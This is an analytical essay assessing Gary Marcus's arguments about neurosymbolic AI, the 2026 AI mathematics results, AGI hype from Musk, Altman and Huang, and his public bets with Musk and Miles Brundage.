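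Marcus's defender has a good point even about the single check at the end. After OpenAI's large release of mathematics in October 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that several AI results without Lean certificates had needed retraction, but none with them had. The network produced original results that were sometimes wrong, and a symbolic checker caught the mistakes. For someone who wants reliable machines, that is a large part of the case for hybrids.

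### How Marcus read the mathematics of 2026

In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus called an OpenAI result on a geometry problem of Erdős's "clearly impressive" but advised scepticism. Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Marcus replied in haste the next day with *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026). He wrote that the unreleased model might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data (computer-generated training examples) in a domain where answers can be checked. He said outsiders could not tell which, because OpenAI had not described the architecture, training, failure rate or procedure. He asked whether the model wrote its proofs in one go or went back and forth with Lean.

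He was right about most of this but wrong about the failure rate. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that the company was publishing the number of problems attempted, along with ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing power used. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the release:

| | OpenAI's October release |
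|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a reported result | 372 (about 9%) |
| Of these, fully solved | 63% |
| Of these, solved in special cases | another 27% |
| Results with a complete Lean certificate | 42% |
| Results that are counterexamples | 21% |
| Average computing power per result | about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |

By these figures, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. Most of these results were general proofs, which are harder to attribute to brute-force search than counterexamples, because a computer can sometimes find a counterexample by checking a great many candidates.

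In November, Marcus responded to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. Marcus argued that if AGI had arrived, Claude would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have produced the proof alone.

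Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, partly supports this. He had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right place to try them. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus describes a collaboration over months, but the timeline in Alpöge's letter covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

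Marcus infers too much from the fact that Claude had guidance. Alpöge's help shows that a human contributed to this proof, but not that Claude could not have managed alone. Needing help with the Riemann hypothesis is also a strange reason to deny that a machine has general intelligence, since generations of mathematicians failed to prove the hypothesis even with help.

Other results from the same autumn needed far less guidance. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which many other results in computer science depended. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that they meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c greater than 0 such that every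 algorithm needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. The exponent in Anthropic's algorithm grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n the algorithm takes fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps, however small c is. It also counts the assignments that meet every condition, which is a harder problem.

An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, generating 14 million tokens (fragments of text) of output. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. There was at least one important exception, a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis that ruled out zeros of the zeta function in a quarter of the region still in doubt. OpenAI said that this result did not come from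 its standard procedure. In August Anthropic had reported another result about the zeta function that Claude reached after "some encouraging prompts", but Marcus was referring to a different sort of guidance.

So the need for a human guide can't be what separates these systems from AGI, at least in mathematics. People still chose the problems, as they do for doctoral students. Marcus would have a stronger argument if he focused on the success rate. By his own standard, an AGI should be able to tell what it can and can't do, and the 9% figure doesn't show whether the model recognised its failures on the other 3,600 problems. The model evidently missed some failures, since OpenAI had to withdraw three proofs and repair fourteen more, although Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

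### The charge of relabelling

In his November post, Marcus described Lean as a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system". Critics say that when an LLM does something he had said LLMs could not do, he relabels ordinary software used alongside it as symbolic AI and credits that software instead. The word "solving" does overstate Lean's part. Lean can fill in some routine steps, but it mainly checks proofs, and it would not have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by itself.

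The charge that Marcus moved the line after the event is less fair. In his 2020 paper, he already counted several well-known systems as hybrids. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, combined neural networks with a search through a tree of possible moves. Marcus also noted that when OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's cube, a conventional algorithm worked out the solution while the neural network moved the fingers. OpenAI's paper about the hand used the word "neural" thirteen times but never used "symbolic". Lean clearly passes the same test, since it binds variables and applies operations to them.

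Connectionists, who explain thought in terms of neural networks, can also reply that they always expected networks to use symbols outside themselves. In the 1986 volumes that revived neural-network research, David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues discussed how a person does long multiplication with pencil and paper. The brain recognises simple patterns such as 3 × 2, and the person writes down the results to keep track of the rest. On this view, an LLM that uses Lean is still a neural network, using Lean as a person uses paper, and connectionists never denied that such a tool would be useful.

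Marcus has two answers to this. The first is that some leading connectionists plainly did argue against what the industry now builds. The same volumes dismissed symbol manipulation as "not of the essence" of human computation, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, later called European investment in hybrids a "huge mistake". The second is that when someone multiplies on paper, the person still does the multiplying. People who apply formal logic to written symbols, or who write and debug programs, show that a brain can manipulate symbols, at least to some degree.

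The second answer is good, but it proves more than Marcus wants. If writing and debugging programs shows that a brain can manipulate symbols, it should show the same about an LLM, which does both. Marcus could then still say that symbol manipulation matters for intelligence, but not that LLMs need to get it from somewhere else.

### Where answers can be checked

Marcus has a better argument that doesn't depend on how Lean is classified. Software can automatically check whether answers in mathematics are right, which isn't possible in most of life. Alpöge and Claude also relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that many people had built over years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing similar. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verification-based methods would help more with mathematics than with other fields. He compares the proof to Deep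 Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little outside chess.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) support the main point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The results on paid freelance work and on Epoch AI's own research tasks also fit this pattern, since no program can reliably grade such work.

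The comparison with Deep Blue is much less convincing. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the model behind OpenAI's August results was a version of Astra, which OpenAI later sold as a general-purpose model, and the October results came from most of the broad areas of mathematics. Marcus also remarks that the Riemann proof may not be useful, but a useless proof can still take a great deal of intelligence to find. Aaronson had already conceded in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for the October results, though he expected the ideas in them to lead to some.

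"Checkable" also covers more than Marcus's examples suggest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, argued after the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Software passes or fails tests, a chip design runs at a measurable speed, and a training method produces a better or worse model. These checks are less certain than a Lean proof, but reinforcement learning only needs a reward that is right most of the time. If Yudkowsky is correct, the limitation Marcus describes is real but doesn't apply to a good deal of economically important work.

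### What would count against the hybrid thesis

In 2020, Marcus considered what it would mean if a perfect neural network were to "descend on us". He wrote that it would be a victory for both neural networks and symbol manipulation if its parts turned out to correspond to variables, bindings and operations, and "a defeat for symbol-manipulation" if none of them did. His "strong bet" was that any robust system would contain some mechanism for binding variables, whether or not its designers intended it.

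Nobody can apply that condition just by watching what a system does. A pure LLM could meet every test of AGI, and Marcus might still be right if researchers then found variable binding in its weights. He admits that such a search may be difficult. This version of the thesis is also compatible with the view he has spent years attacking, that developers can reach AGI by training a big enough network and letting it learn the rest.

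Marcus makes a riskier claim when he advises engineers to build in symbolic machinery because training alone won't produce it. Researchers could test this by training two versions of the same model with the same computing power, giving only one of them proof checkers and code interpreters during and after training. They would then test both on unfamiliar problems, including open-ended ones that people have to grade. If the version without symbolic help did about as well and as reliably, Marcus's advice would be wrong, whatever researchers later found in the weights. If it fell well behind even on tasks where no checker could help, that would be better evidence for hybrids than any of the proofs of 2026. Outsiders can run only half of this experiment, by switching off a model's tools, but the companies that train the models could run all of it.

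## The AGI claims he calls hype, and his bets against them

The companies that could run this experiment also make some of the boldest claims about AGI, and Marcus calls many of those claims hype. He uses the word for confident claims that go beyond the evidence and serve the interests of whoever makes them. If a researcher honestly gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and explains her reasoning, she hasn't hyped anything, even if AGI doesn't arrive by then.

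Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) suggested in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000* that Musk's talk of imminent AGI might help Tesla by drawing attention away from the problems with its self-driving software. They wrote that he should bet on his claims if he believed them.

Hype in this sense can be sincere. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complains that warnings of human extinction have led investors to give the AI companies billions more. Yet he accepts that at least some people at those companies believe the warnings. This makes self-interest a poor way to tell hype from honest forecasting. Almost everyone who knows enough to forecast AI has something to gain from being believed, including Marcus, who has a newsletter and several books. It is more useful to ask how confident the speaker was, what evidence there was at the time, and whether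 the speaker named a result that would prove the claim wrong.

### Musk, Altman and Huang

In April 2024, Musk said his guess was that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, grades this "mostly false" and adds that the uneven abilities of current AI make it hard to judge. Because Musk hedged, the claim could pass for an honest forecast that failed. His next one is harder to excuse. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and otherwise would come "next year for sure". He had missed, or was about to miss, his first deadline, and he set a later one with more confidence. By then he also had his own AI company, xAI.

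Sam Altman wrote on his blog in January 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". That month he also said that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029, so the forecast is still open. He also said the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists that prediction as a miss, which is a little harsh because he said only that it "may" happen. His claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI comes closest to hype in Marcus's sense, because no outsider could check it and it was useful to a company that needed investors.

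OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, took her headline from the company's president, Greg Brockman. His other remarks, quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, were much more guarded. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", which is hard to refute because it only defends a feeling. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that the company was not officially calling Astra AGI, although Brockman personally thought "we're there".

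A few days earlier, Altman had reportedly said on a podcast that AGI was "like an irrelevant marketing term". The only source is a personal blog post, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026). If the quotation is accurate, it fits badly with both Brockman's slogan and Altman's own confidence in 2025.

Jensen Huang didn't hedge. His whole post, quoted in Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026), is five short sentences. One is "AGI has arrived" and two are about Nvidia's chips, more than 100,000 of which OpenAI had used to train Astra, with another 400,000 on the way. He gave no definition of AGI and no test for it. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such announcement of the year. Of all these claims, Huang's fits Marcus's idea of hype best. A chip seller could still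 be right about AGI, but his post gives no reason to think he is.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and probably a real advance. The ARC Prize Foundation had found that Astra kept compact symbolic notes on the state and controls of each unfamiliar game it played. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for years, found this "extraordinarily vindicating". He doubted the ability would be robust in open-ended work, and he challenged Brockman to try Astra on ten tasks from a bet he had made in 2024.

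### What he thinks the hype costs

In *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus describes a dozen immediate dangers of generative AI, including mass-produced political disinformation, defamation, deepfake pornography, leaks of private data, the use of writers' and artists' work without their consent, and too much reliance on unreliable systems. He also argues that AI companies use inflated promises to win over the public and keep governments from regulating them.

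Hype plausibly contributes to overreliance on chatbots, because people who think a chatbot is nearly as intelligent as a person may not check its answers. It is less closely connected to the other dangers. A deepfake hurts its victim whether or not anyone believes AGI is near, so the industry would still need most of the regulation Marcus wants even if it made more modest claims.

He also complains that spending on LLMs deprives other research of resources. He warned in 2023 that every company was using similar techniques and data. He is probably partly right, since researchers and chips are scarce and a laboratory that works on something else has to compete for them. But investors funded LLMs because they expected large returns, and they might not have funded hybrids otherwise. Some of the money has also paid for things Marcus wanted, if he is right about what Astra does.

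### Two challenges to Musk

The point of a bet is that the speaker has to name a result that would count as failure, and pay if it happens. Marcus first tried this in his 2022 letter to Musk, who had just said that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. He offered $100,000 and, with Ernest Davis, drew up five tasks:

- follow a film and explain its characters and their motives
- do the same for a novel, going beyond the literal text
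- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check

Musk would win if AI could do three of them. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other people added to it, bringing it to $500,000 within days. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet. Musk had not replied when Wadhwa and Marcus wrote about it on 3 June, and there is no sign that he ever accepted.

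He might have done well to accept. An early snapshot of Metaculus's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows that in January 2025, forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030.

The second challenge concerned Musk's guess about the end of 2025, and Marcus would almost certainly have won it. Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor named Damion Hankejh had offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk doesn't appear to have accepted this bet either. His silence proves little about what he believed, because someone so rich has many reasons to ignore a stranger's wager.

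### The bet with Miles Brundage

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, did accept a bet. He and Marcus published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

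Suppose Brundage puts the probability of eight or more successes at p. He breaks even when his expected gain equals his expected loss:

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p), so p = 20,000 / 22,000 = 10/11, or about 91%

The bet therefore makes financial sense for Brundage only if he is more than 91% confident of winning. (Both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, but this doesn't change the figure if each would otherwise have given the money to a charity of his own choosing.) Marcus gains on average if Brundage's chance of winning is below 91%, so he could accept these odds even if he thought he would probably lose. He and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. The odds came from Brundage, who wrote in 2025 that he expected "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027". In the early Metaculus snapshot, 54 forecasters gave Brundage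 a 17% chance of winning, and at that probability he would lose about $16,000 on average.

A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Nobody needs to have done the task already. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some extent, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. The kitchen task is gone because Marcus and Brundage left out robotics. For the remaining tasks, the evidence in late 2026 looks like this:

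1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions. In 2024 Google showed its Gemini 1.5 Pro model picking out details from a 44-minute silent comedy. The film dated from 1924, though, so the model may have read about it, and finding a detail is easier than getting a joke.
2. Read new novels and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive. Taylor, reviewing 2025, thought that AI could perhaps do this.
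3. Write biographies and obituaries of the length and quality found in *The New York Times*, without inventing anything. Models write fluently enough, so the difficulty is probably getting every fact right.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it. Astra outperformed people on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, according to the ARC Prize figures that Marcus quotes. Those games are small, and "almost any" covers much longer and more complicated ones.
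5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases. By the end of 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued hundreds of court cases involving material that AI had made up. They show what happens when lawyers don't check a chatbot's work, which is different from what the best system could do with access to a legal database.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert. By April 2026 the best models had an 80% success rate on METR's three-hour tasks, which is impressive but nowhere near bug-free.
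7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms. Evidence on this and on the books is thin. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster considered whether AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure or visual novel as good as the best of its kind, and the two AI models consulted agreed that it could not yet.
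9. Make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" scientific discoveries with little or no human help. The best candidates are the mathematical results of 2026, above all the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, whose core algorithm Claude found alone. The judges would have to decide whether a theorem is a scientific discovery.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check. AI is closest to success here.

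The progress on proofs is very recent. In May 2026, Meta published what it presented as formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, but they were full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In early September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts agreed that it had worked. By November, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. That month, the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in the published papers.

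Marcus and Brundage had made this task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The AI now has to formalise 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right, but the papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or that can be reached with limited extra reading. Formalising a few famous proofs does not pass that test, though it would be surprising if no AI passed it by the end of 2027.

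On 3 September Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This was reasonable under the bet as written, since most of the tasks require reliability and nobody had reported a trial before the judges. The claim looks less safe after the autumn's work on proofs. Marcus had earlier forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and Taylor marks that forecast as correct.

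The books, the screenplays and the discoveries matter most to the outcome. If AI fails at all three, it can score at most seven and Marcus wins. If it manages one, Brundage needs all seven of the other tasks, and if it manages two, he needs six of them.

This favours Marcus but also limits what a win would show. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, but they don't say that seven would be evidence against it. Very few people could win a Pulitzer, let alone an Oscar and a Nobel as well. Marcus would win the bet if an AI failed at those three tasks and did the other seven, even though that AI would arguably meet his 2022 definition.

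The bet is also odd for someone who argues that behaviour alone can't prove general intelligence. The judges will look at what AI systems do, so a system that wrote an excellent novel by a shallow method would pass. Marcus can reply that "strong evidence" is less than proof, and that a new film or novel is harder to prepare for than a benchmark. The judges may also consider how general the successful systems are. That seems a fair defence, but it commits him to treating the right kind of behaviour as strong evidence of general intelligence. His disagreement with Chen and his co-authors is then mostly about which tasks to use and how reliably a machine must do them.

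### His own forecasts

In August 2023 Marcus asked whether generative AI would be a financial dud. He soon added that OpenAI would lose its lead because its rivals were using the same methods, and that price wars would make it hard to profit. On 13 November 2026, he wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that the end might be near. By his figures, Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had fallen 54%. He said Anthropic, which had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion when it went public, would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. He admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected".

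Revenue supports a different conclusion from share prices. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached a rate of $100 billion by July, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September Anthropic alone was earning about $65 billion a year. A product with these sales is not a dud in the ordinary sense, and a price of $1.5 trillion would be hard to explain if it were.

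Marcus's forecast about profits has held up better. In the November post, he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter when Anthropic received heavy subsidies from Musk. He cited a report that the Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop, about two months of Anthropic's revenue at the September rate. He also worried that many AI companies relied on Nvidia for financing, and that some could be in trouble if Nvidia became more cautious.

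So a crash remains possible even if the technology works. But "this will collapse at some point" can't be proven wrong because it gives no date, which is the fault Marcus finds in other people's claims about AGI. The turmoil of mid-November didn't settle the matter. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Nvidia had replaced Huang as chief executive before Marcus wrote, and that the market then fell so far that President Trump intervened to have him reinstated.

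Marcus also misjudged AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the kind of progress that AI made in 2026, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The forecast was right even though it looked like hype by Marcus's standard, since Schmidt invests in AI and his claim went beyond what most experts believed.

Like Schmidt's critics, many forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. When Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results, superforecasters were among those who had expected the slowest progress. AI researchers did better but also underestimated the pace. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but he still forecast a score of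 only 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and AI had reached 94% by September. The leaders of AI companies were generally slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

By contrast, most of the predictions about 2025 that Taylor collected overestimated AI. Both findings can be true. Taylor picked out notable predictions about the near future, and she notes that the people who make them tend to be unusually bullish. Many of Todd's figures come from panels and surveys, where people answer the same question whether or not they have anything exciting to say. Marcus mostly addresses the sort of claim that Taylor collected, and he is often right about those. He goes wrong when he treats a missed deadline as a sign that progress is slow, because if something predicted for 2025 happens in 2026, that prediction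 was still much closer than one for 2054.

The forecasters Todd faults for underestimating AI did get the economy about right. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there have been none.
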